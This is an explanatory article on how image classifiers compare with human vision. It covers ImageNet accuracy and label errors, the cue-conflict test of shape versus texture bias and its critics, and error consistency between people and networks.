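# Image classifiers modelled on human perception, and whether resembling people costs accuracy

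## How people and image classifiers recognise objects

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. On the field's standard test, the best classifiers now match or exceed trained people, but they often rely on different evidence, and they misclassify different pictures. Vision scientists and engineers have therefore tried to build classifiers that are more like people, partly to model human vision and partly in the hope that they will handle unfamiliar images better. They call this resemblance human alignment, a loose term that can refer to a classifier's choices, its mistakes or its internal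 measure of which things are alike. Researchers disagree about whether this resemblance reduces accuracy, and about whether human-like mistakes make a classifier easier for its users to predict.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with one value for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. A single value carries almost no information about the object, since most values change when the camera moves slightly, even though the object is the same. The network passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A layer near the end produces a list of perhaps one or two thousand numbers, which is the network's representation of the image. Images that the network treats as alike have similar lists.

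A last layer computes one score per class from the representation, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Some tests use broader categories than the classifier does, such as "dog" instead of 118 breeds. Researchers can then add up the probabilities of all the classes in each category, as in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026).

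Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in a labelled photograph and computes a penalty from the probability given to the correct class, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example above, the penalty is 0.35 if the first class is correct and 1.35 if the second is. The procedure then uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this over the whole collection of photographs many times.

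The penalty depends only on the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class, and nothing in the procedure takes account of how a person would recognise the object. The classifier can lower the penalty by using any pattern in the pixels that tends to accompany the label, whether the pattern is in the object, its surface or the lawn behind it. A given shortfall in the probability of "tabby cat" brings the same penalty whether the missing probability went to "Persian cat" or to "fire engine".

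Most image classifiers in this field belong to one of three families of network. A convolutional network uses filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond wherever the pixels beneath them match their pattern. Early filters respond to edges and colour contrasts, and later layers combine their outputs over wider areas. AlexNet, the network that made this approach dominant in 2012, had five convolutional layers, three further layers and 60 million weights, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and relates every patch to every other from the first layer on. This operation, called self-attention, replaces convolution and gives the network access to the whole image at once, according to *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*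 (2026).

Vision-language models differ from other image classifiers more in their training data than in their architecture, and they often contain a vision transformer. They train on images paired with text, so that a photograph and its caption end up with similar representations. To classify an image, the model compares the image's representation with those of the class names and picks the nearest. Chat systems that accept images are a newer type of vision-language model, and they are harder to test because they answer in free text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put all 1,000 class names into the prompt, but 5% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 27% from the open model LLaVA-OneVision were still outside the list. They matched each of these answers to the closest class name, which raised the scores.

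### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million images, and most researchers now mean this subset by "ImageNet". The contest counted a classifier as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winners' error rate by this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% with AlexNet in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the classification event.

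Top-1 accuracy is stricter and is now the usual measure. It is the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct label, normally over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Random guessing would score 0.1%. As of 2026, the best well-documented classifiers score about 91%. *OmniVec2* (2025) gives 93.6% for its own network in one passage but 89.3% in another, so the lower figure is safer.

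How much room is left above 91% depends on the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel the entire validation set. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, found several valid labels on a third of the images, and found no object from any ImageNet class on 3.8%. Leaving out that last group, they scored classifiers against both sets of labels, accepting any valid label in the corrected set:

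| Classifier | Kind | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | vision transformer | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | convolutional network | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP2-g | vision-language model | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | vision transformer | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | chat system | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Surprisingly, EVA-02, in the top row, gains almost nothing from having its right answers recognised, whereas GPT-5.4 gains five points. A calculation from the figures suggests why. The annotators rejected the original label on 4,150 of the images in the table. EVA-02 gives too few valid answers on the other images to account for its 91.3%, so it must have given the rejected label on at least roughly 1,370 of the 4,150. Some of those labels may be right, since the annotators were not experts on snakes or beetles. Still, part of a high score seems to come from reproducing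 patterns in how people and search engines assembled the collection. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had earlier found similar evidence. For nearly a third of the images with several objects, the official label was not the object that people picked as the main one, yet in some classes networks still predicted the official label.

Comparing these scores with people's is hard. The first serious attempt, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), used two annotators who taught themselves the classes. With five guesses per image, one was wrong on 5.1% of images and the other on 12.0%. In early 2015 researchers began to claim "superhuman" accuracy for their networks, and later that year the network ResNet reduced the error to 3.57%. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, thought the claims premature. Five guesses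 make some distinctions trivial (ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier can name them all), while under top-1 accuracy an observer is marked wrong for naming the desk when the official label is the laptop on it. They used multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that expert reviewers judged valid for the image. Five of the researchers then trained on the classes, wrote a 400-page guide to them, and labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. On the ImageNet half of those images they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best network. The people lost most of their points on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best of them scored over 99%.

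Networks passed that person within two years. After correcting the labels once more, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, put the best human at 97.4% and two large networks at 97.8% and 98.6%. The person was still ahead on inanimate objects, 99.0% to 98.8%, but on a test of this size that gap is about one photograph. Vasudevan and colleagues still judged about 40% of the errors made by ViT-3B, the network that scored 97.8%, to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to someone who knew the classes. By 2025 human-level scores were common. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested hundreds of public networks and found 111, or 30%, within the human range and four above it.

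### Shape, constancy and degree

Psychologists cannot directly observe how people recognise objects, so they infer it from behaviour. Much of the work on human-like classifiers builds on a few regularities they found this way.

People name objects mainly by shape. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small, blue, U-shaped piece of wood and told them it was "a dax". They then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched the dax in size and material but not in shape. Asked which of these was a dax, the children chose the U-shaped ones, and adults did the same in later experiments, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog*. Psychologists call this preference a shape bias, and *Competition Between Object Topology and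 Surface Features* describes it as favouring shape over colour, texture and size. Its origin is controversial, but one clue is that most of the nouns a two-year-old already knows name things of similar shape. The experiment tested new words for simple toys, so it does not directly show that adults rely on shape when they recognise a familiar animal in a photograph.

Irving Biederman's recognition-by-components theory, from 1987, describes how the brain might represent shape. He proposed that the visual system breaks an object into simple solids, such as cylinders, cones and bricks, which he called geons. About three dozen geons would be enough, because their arrangement carries much of the information. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle on its side is a mug, and the same two parts with the handle on top make a pail. The visual system could tell geons apart by properties that stay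 the same when the viewpoint changes. The apparent length of an edge varies as the viewer moves, but whether it is straight or curved almost never does. *Unsupervised invariance learning of transformation sequences in a model of object recognition* lists other such properties, including whether a surface is convex or concave. The theory does not explain how to get from a real photograph to a set of geons, and it does not easily distinguish an apple from a pear. But it shows how a description could identify an object without including its colour or texture.

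The theory also addresses people's ability to recognise an object despite irrelevant changes, such as those in viewpoint, lighting, size on the retina and background (Bart and Hegdé, 2012, *Invariant Recognition of Visual Objects*). In a classic experiment, Biederman and Eric Cooper showed people line drawings of objects, then showed the objects again, some at a different size. People recognised them equally fast at either size, according to *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields*. In *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments*, Bart and Hegdé (2012) ruled out long familiarity with the objects by using novel computer-generated shapes called digital embryos. People who learned to recognise individual embryos under different lighting could then do so even from fragments, provided the fragments carried the relevant information. This tolerance has limits,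 and unfamiliar viewpoints in particular can slow people down. A convolutional network has some tolerance for changes of position by design, since it applies the same filter across the whole image, but it has to learn to tolerate most other changes through training.

Finally, people treat category membership and similarity as matters of degree. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate how well various items exemplified their categories. They rated robins as excellent examples of birds and penguins as poor ones, although both are birds. Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity judgements, unlike distances, can depend on the direction of comparison. People judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. The usual training label treats a robin and a penguin as full members of their respective classes and does not record how similar either is to a duck.

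### Coarse and fine detail

Shape and texture tend to differ in scale, and vision scientists describe scale by spatial frequency, the number of times a light-dark pattern repeats over a given distance. Take a photograph of a tabby cat, 224 pixels wide. The broad alternation of pale cat and dark sofa might repeat twice across the picture, the stripes of the coat 20 times and the single hairs 100 times. (A real outline is less tidy than this, because a sharp edge contains fine detail as well as coarse.)

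A low-pass filter, such as a blur, removes high frequencies and keeps low ones. The common Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This multiplies the contrast of a pattern with $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. With a width of three pixels, the cat-and-sofa pattern keeps 99% of its contrast, the stripes keep about 24%, and the hairs vanish. Most people would still call the soft, faintly striped shape a cat.

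People see some spatial frequencies better than others. The contrast sensitivity function gives, for each frequency, one divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a striped pattern. Frequency is measured here in cycles per degree of visual angle, so it depends on viewing distance. In good light, sensitivity is highest at around two to five cycles per degree, declines for coarser patterns, and falls steeply for finer ones until, at about 50 or 60, even black and white stripes merge into grey. If the cat photograph spans ten degrees, about the width of a fist at arm's length, the cat's stripes lie at two cycles per degree and its hairs at ten, and both are visible. From ten times as far away, the stripes lie at 20 and the hairs at 100, which is too fine to see, while the cat-and-sofa pattern has moved up to two, near the peak. People therefore get daily practice in recognising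 things from coarse structure alone. A classifier receives the same grid of pixels whatever the distance, and standard training does nothing to discourage it from relying on the hairs.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

A person and an image classifier can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose each labels 1,000 photographs and gets 90% right, so each mislabels 100. They might mislabel the same 100 photographs or entirely different ones, in which case they would disagree about 200. If their errors were unrelated, both would mislabel about ten of the same photographs.

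Real observers share some mistakes but not all. On 258 images from the 2014 contest, the less practised of the two annotators and the network GoogLeNet both failed on seven; the person alone failed on 24 and the network alone on eight. Two networks can differ nearly as much. Vasudevan and colleagues examined a pair in which the stronger network corrected 209 of the other's 378 mistakes but, on a first count, made 170 errors on images that the other had got right. Error consistency is a measure of how much mistakes overlap beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

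Observers can fail on the same images without sharing a method, because a wrong label makes every observer who recognises the object look mistaken. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong and found that 61% of those with a settled annotation were mislabelled, against 11.1% of the whole set. Shared successes are even weaker evidence of a shared method. One observer may recognise a cow by its outline, another by the texture of its hide, as networks often do, and a third by the pasture. All three will be right about cows in a field, and their answers will differ only on unusual pictures, such as a cow on a beach or a cow-shaped object with an elephant's skin.

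## Testing whether a classifier relies on shape or texture

The field's best-known test uses pictures like the cow with an elephant's skin. Each cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, so an observer's answer indicates whether shape or texture carried more weight. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these images and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs). People nearly always named the shape, while the networks mostly named the texture. This was unexpected because such networks were usually described as assembling edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Much of the later work on human-like classifiers starts from this result. Several groups have since criticised the test, and one has concluded that the networks have no texture bias.

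### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, five of them animals (such as cats and elephants) and the rest man-made objects (such as boats, chairs and keyboards). They took the shapes from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten per category, and the textures from 48 other photographs, three per category. The texture photographs of animals were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Man-made objects seldom have a distinctive surface, so their texture photographs showed many of the same object crowded together, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly, because they could not test whether a network favoured elephant skin, for example, unless it could recognise that skin by itself.

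They merged the photographs by style transfer, an algorithm that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It passes both photographs through a network that can already classify images and stores the responses of the network's filters. From the object photograph it takes the responses of a deep layer at every position, which preserve the layout. From the texture photograph it takes only how strongly each pair of filters responds together. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, this quantity is

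$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

The sum runs over all positions, so it records that grey areas tend to have fine wrinkles but not where they are in the picture. The algorithm then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until its layout resembles that of the object photograph and its sums resemble those of the texture photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 possible pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The score leaves out 80 of these 1,280 images because their shape and texture come from the same category and so don't conflict.

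Ten people took the main test. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and a noise pattern for another 200. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons, one per category. The noise pattern limits the brain's processing of the image, which makes for a fairer comparison with a network that processes the image in a single pass. In the instructions, the researchers did not mention shape or texture, and they told people that there was no right or wrong answer. They converted the networks' predictions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

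The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the observer labelled by shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number labelled by texture. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, "cat" counts towards the first and "elephant" towards the second. Any other answer counts towards neither. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave this image a 64% probability of being an "Indian elephant".

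### Scores from 2018 to 2026

Two later studies extended the original results. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, including chat systems, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised the test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, but also ran it on dozens of networks.

| Observer | Kind | Shape bias | Measured by |
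|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Chat systems of 2023–24, average | vision-language model | 61.6% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | vision-language model | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | convolutional network | 50.4% | Kim and colleagues |
| AlexNet | convolutional network | 42.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | convolutional network | 31.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
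| CMT-B | vision transformer with convolutions | 29.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional network | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | convolutional network | 17.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |

The ResNet-50 result is easy to reproduce, and Kim and colleagues got 22.2%. But they measured AlexNet at only 26.4%, so for some networks the score seems to depend on details of the training or set-up.

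Gavrikov and colleagues gave the chat systems a lettered list of the 16 categories and asked which option best described the image. The systems scored between 53% and 74%. Most scored higher than CLIP, even though many use CLIP to process images, so the language part evidently affects how much a system relies on shape or texture. Prompts that asked for the shape or the texture shifted the score only within the range of 49% to 72%. At the time, the only classifiers known to reach the human level were built from image generators.

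The nearest evidence for current models comes from a related test in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined the coarse structure of one photograph, which is only a rough stand-in for shape, with the fine detail of another, and collected ten human answers per image. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time. Four open-weight vision-language models did so between 42% (the smaller of two Gemma 4 models) and 60% (InternVL3.5-8B) of the time, rising only to between 57% and 68% when explicitly told to name the coarse object. The models matched people closely in another of the paper's tests. Any image can be split into waves of light and dark, and the researchers combined the strengths of the waves from one photograph with their positions from another. The positions largely determine where the edges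 fall. People named the object that supplied the positions 97% of the time, and the four models did so more than 99% of the time.

### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias leaves out every image on which the observer's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary classifiers. The first classifier's answers match the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%, while the second's match the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first matches neither on 90% of the images. Random guessing among the 16 categories would match the shape about 6% of the time and the texture equally often, giving a shape bias of 50%, more than twice that of ResNet-50.

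This happens with real networks too. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, tested an AlexNet that still had its random starting weights. It named the shape on 5.75% of the images and had a shape bias of 0.466. They proposed an accuracy-corrected shape bias:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\text{shape bias} \times \text{shape accuracy}}$$

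Shape accuracy is the share of all images labelled by shape. On this measure, the untrained AlexNet drops to 16.4%, and the two imaginary classifiers get 25% and 80%. Among more than 100 trained networks, Doshi and colleagues found none above 52.5%. Where shape bias had risen, weaker use of texture accounted for at least as much of the rise as better use of shape. They concluded that no network represented shape strongly and that there had been little progress since AlexNet.

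That conclusion goes too far, because shape accuracy on cue-conflict images still depends on preference. A classifier that recognised both cues perfectly and named each half the time would have a shape accuracy of only 50%. To measure ability, a test has to remove the choice between cues. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, introduced such a test. It uses sets of 16 square patches, made with an image generator, that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a classifier cannot use texture to tell them apart. It scores only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

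The best of the 86 networks tested came close to the human score. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar top-1 accuracies on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, but the first, which had learned from labels alone, recognised both pictures in 24% of the pairs, while the second, which had learned from images paired with text, did so in 78%. The score correlates with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Three methods known to raise shape bias, including training on stylised images, barely changed the score. A higher shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network has become better at recognising whole shapes.

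Kim and colleagues also object that the scoring considers only the 16 categories. If a classifier's first choice among all 1,000 classes is a rabbit and its second is a cat, the test counts its answer as "cat", because rabbit is not on the list. When restricted to the list, the convolutional networks they tested named the shape on 20% of the images and the texture on 30%. When their first choice among all 1,000 classes had to be right, those figures fell to 4% and 21%. A defender of the scoring can fairly reply that the people tested also had to choose from 16 icons, and some of them may have first thought of something else, such as a rabbit.

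### Whether the images are fair

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise other objections, about the pictures, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" also carry colour and often recognisable pieces of objects. In an image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs are visible, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to their shape. This is likely because of how Geirhos and colleagues chose their textures, since 11 of the 16 categories are man-made objects. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture's category a larger share of the image. Burgert and colleagues add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

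Kim and colleagues checked whether people can recognise the cues. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in samples of the original images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed with one another less about the textures than the shapes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Style transfer does not ensure that the two cues are equally visible. In one image that combines a keyboard with an elephant's skin, the keyboard is barely visible.

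This weakens the human score as a measure of preference, since people cannot choose a texture they do not recognise. But it does not fully explain the score. If people had named shapes and textures in proportion to how often they can recognise them, their shape bias would have been 78 / (78 + 42), or 65%, well below 96%. The comparison is rough, because one study took place in a laboratory and the other was a web survey. Geirhos and colleagues also told ten other people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but these people still named the shape more often.

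The networks' scores depend heavily on how the images are made. When Geirhos and colleagues used a simpler method as a control, cutting the texture out along the object's silhouette and leaving the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories from 12 angles each, and covered each picture with 100 different textures, on a black background. They made two versions of the resulting 120,000 images, one with the shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, and one with only the outline.

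The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% on the original images, 56% on the outlines and 69% with shading. The average over five networks rose from 56% to 70%. The categories differ from the original ones, so the background and the shading may not explain the whole difference. Still, ResNet-50's shape bias varied so much between sets of images that it does not have a fixed preference that one set can measure.

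People still named the shape far more often than the networks did. Cutler and colleagues tested 125 students, who named the shape correctly on 87% of the outlines and 92% of the shaded images. Unlike the networks, the students were told to name the shape, but this cannot account for the gap. The networks named the shape on 35% of the outlines and the texture on 27%, so they would have reached only 62% even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer.

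People and networks also benefited most from shading at different viewing angles. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when they saw an object from an unusual angle, such as from behind, but made no significant difference from a typical angle, where they scored 95% with or without it. The networks gained 12 percentage points from typical angles and eight from unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while the networks process it as another surface pattern, which helps most with the views that are common in their training photographs.

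### Testing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflict altogether. They take an ordinary photograph, suppress one cue, and measure how much accuracy survives. To disrupt the overall shape they cut the image into a grid of three by three squares and shuffle them, and to disrupt the shape of parts they do the same with a grid of six by six. To suppress texture they use a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To suppress colour they convert the image to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that observers kept:

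| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The second column shows that ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognises objects by texture alone. Each square in the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its surface pattern intact, so a classifier that relied only on such patterns should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, the shape of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. The results also vary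 with the subject matter. Smoothing reduced accuracy much more for networks trained on satellite images than for those trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense because fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

One good objection to this experiment is that it did not suppress shape and texture equally. By the researchers' own measurements on ImageNet photographs, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling with the finer grid left only 18% of the shape. Another is that shuffling introduces artificial edges. When Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of an eight-by-eight grid over intact photographs, ResNet-50 kept only 54% of its accuracy. It kept 7% when the photographs were actually shuffled, so the lines explain a good part of the loss, but not all of it. Finally, most of the 800 photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence,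 so they probably show typical views in which several cues indicate the same answer. A classifier that loses one cue in such a photograph can use another, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that it had been ignoring the missing cue.

Kim and colleagues also test the cues separately, but they show each one by itself. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 300 images in each of 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A shape image shows the object's contours in white on black, after a blur has removed the surface detail. A texture image consists of patches from inside the object, rearranged so that no outline remains. In a survey, 66 people identified the shapes with 99% accuracy and the textures with 87%.

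For classifiers, the score depends on how high the correct label ranks among all 1,000 classes. If $r_i$ is its rank for image $i$, then over $N$ images

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

The correct answer contributes 1 to the score if the classifier ranks it first, 0.5 if second, and 0.01 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate the score separately for shape and texture, so a classifier can do well or badly on both. ResNet-50 scores about the same on shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). BagNet-33 serves as a check. It processes only areas of 33 by 33 pixels at a time, so it should rely on texture, and it scores 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

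The two benchmarks disagree most about adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny alterations chosen to mislead it. On cue-conflict images, the strongest version that Kim and colleagues tested raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74%. On REFINED-BIAS, the network's sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its sensitivity to texture from 0.57 to 0.50. Three networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape showed a significant shift towards shape on REFINED-BIAS but not on the cue-conflict images. Three networks are a small sample, and matching researchers' expectations is an imperfect way to validate a test. Kim and colleagues report that Burgert and colleagues' measure failed the same check.

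REFINED-BIAS also has drawbacks. It never shows both cues together, so it measures what a classifier can recognise but not which cue the classifier would follow if the two conflicted. The shapes and textures come from different categories, and when Kim and colleagues tried categories with less distinctive cues, the effect of shape-oriented training was no longer detectable. The shape images, which are white contours on black, also look unlike photographs. Before making their cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues tried line drawings and silhouettes, and networks did much worse on them than people. They turned to style transfer partly because they could not tell whether the networks did worse because the texture was missing or because drawings differ from the images used in training. The same doubt applies to REFINED-BIAS, though less strongly. The convolutional networks averaged a top-1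 accuracy of 46% on its shape images.

### What survives of the original claim

The broad claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture instead of shape is no longer tenable. ResNet-50 names the shape more often than the texture on Cutler and colleagues' images, responds about equally to both on REFINED-BIAS, and fails when shuffling destroys an object's parts but leaves its surface intact. The 22% figure is reproducible, but it describes one network's behaviour on one unusual set of images.

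The critics' own data still support the claim that networks with standard ImageNet training give more weight to surface detail, and less to the overall form of an object, than people do. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. Burgert and colleagues describe this as a difference in reliance on local shape, since the network's largest loss came from shuffling. But the shape of small parts is closer to what Geirhos and colleagues called texture than their critics allow. The original study explicitly counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, including the small bottle shapes. On that definition, much of the dispute is about what to call evidence between a surface pattern and a whole outline, and both sides agree that networks depend on it more than people do.

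The difference also depends more on training than on the type of network. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, shuffling reduced CLIP's accuracy by almost exactly as much as people's, and modern training closed most of the gap between ResNet-50 and people. Cutler and colleagues suggest that one reason ImageNet encourages the use of texture is that its classes include a silky terrier and a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which are easier to tell apart by coat than by outline. The people in these experiments, by contrast, only had to distinguish categories such as dogs and boats.

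A network that favours texture can still represent shape. Cutler and colleagues took a vision transformer that named the shape on 62% of their shaded images and retrained only its last layer, which turns the representation into a label. Its accuracy on shape rose to 97.7%. That figure is inflated because the training and test images showed the same 100 objects. But the earlier layers had not changed, so the information about shape was already in the representation, and the original last layer had given it too little weight.

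## Testing whether a classifier makes the same mistakes as people

Two classifiers with the same shape bias can fail on different photographs, so researchers also compare classifiers with people image by image. The standard measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters. By this measure, a classifier's mistakes in most tests still match a person's less closely than another person's do. The size of the gap is hard to determine because the score also depends on accuracy, the choice of images and how long people look at them.

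### Error consistency

Suppose a person and a model classify the same images, and a researcher records only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement would occur even if their mistakes were unrelated. If the person's accuracy is $p_1$ and the model's is $p_2$, the expected agreement is

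$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same images. A negative score means they tend to fail on different ones.

If a person is right on 80% of 1,000 images and a model is right on 90%, their expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. If they agree on 80% of the images, error consistency is 0.06 / 0.26, or 0.23. The person makes 200 mistakes and the model makes 100. They both get 50 of the same images wrong, compared with an expected 20 if their mistakes were unrelated. So a score of 0.23 can mean that half of the model's mistakes are on images the person also gets wrong.

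Their unequal accuracies also cap the score. Even if the person had failed on every image that the model got wrong, the person would have made 100 mistakes that the model did not. Agreement could not exceed 90%, so error consistency could not exceed 0.16 / 0.26, or 0.62. A model that makes no mistakes always scores 0, because its observed and expected agreement with the person both equal the person's accuracy.

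*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some images and responds independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied results. If their accuracies differ, it equals that share multiplied by a correction factor, which is 1 when the person is right on exactly half of the images. In the example above the factor is 1.23, so the model would reach an error consistency of 0.23 by copying the person on about 19% of the images.

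Even a high score does not prove that two observers use the same method. The score depends only on whether each answer is right, so if a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a truck, that counts as agreement.

In the first tests, Geirhos and colleagues ran 16 convolutional networks on silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images that ten people had classified for the 2018 study of texture bias. On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. On the line drawings and cue-conflict images, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make more human-like mistakes. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and which some researchers considered the best model of the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

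### The model-vs-human benchmark

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, extended the comparison to 17 sets of altered images, now known as the model-vs-human benchmark. Five sets contain sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other 12 contain photographs with changes such as added noise, reduced contrast, blur, false colours or rotation, most at several strengths.

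Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in total, in a darkened room. In each trial, an image less than six centimetres wide appeared for 200 milliseconds on a screen about a metre away. A noise pattern, or mask, followed, as in the cue-conflict test, and the person then chose one of 16 everyday categories. People might well have done better with more time. Several people, typically four to six, saw each image, because their individual mistakes can be compared only if they classify the same pictures.

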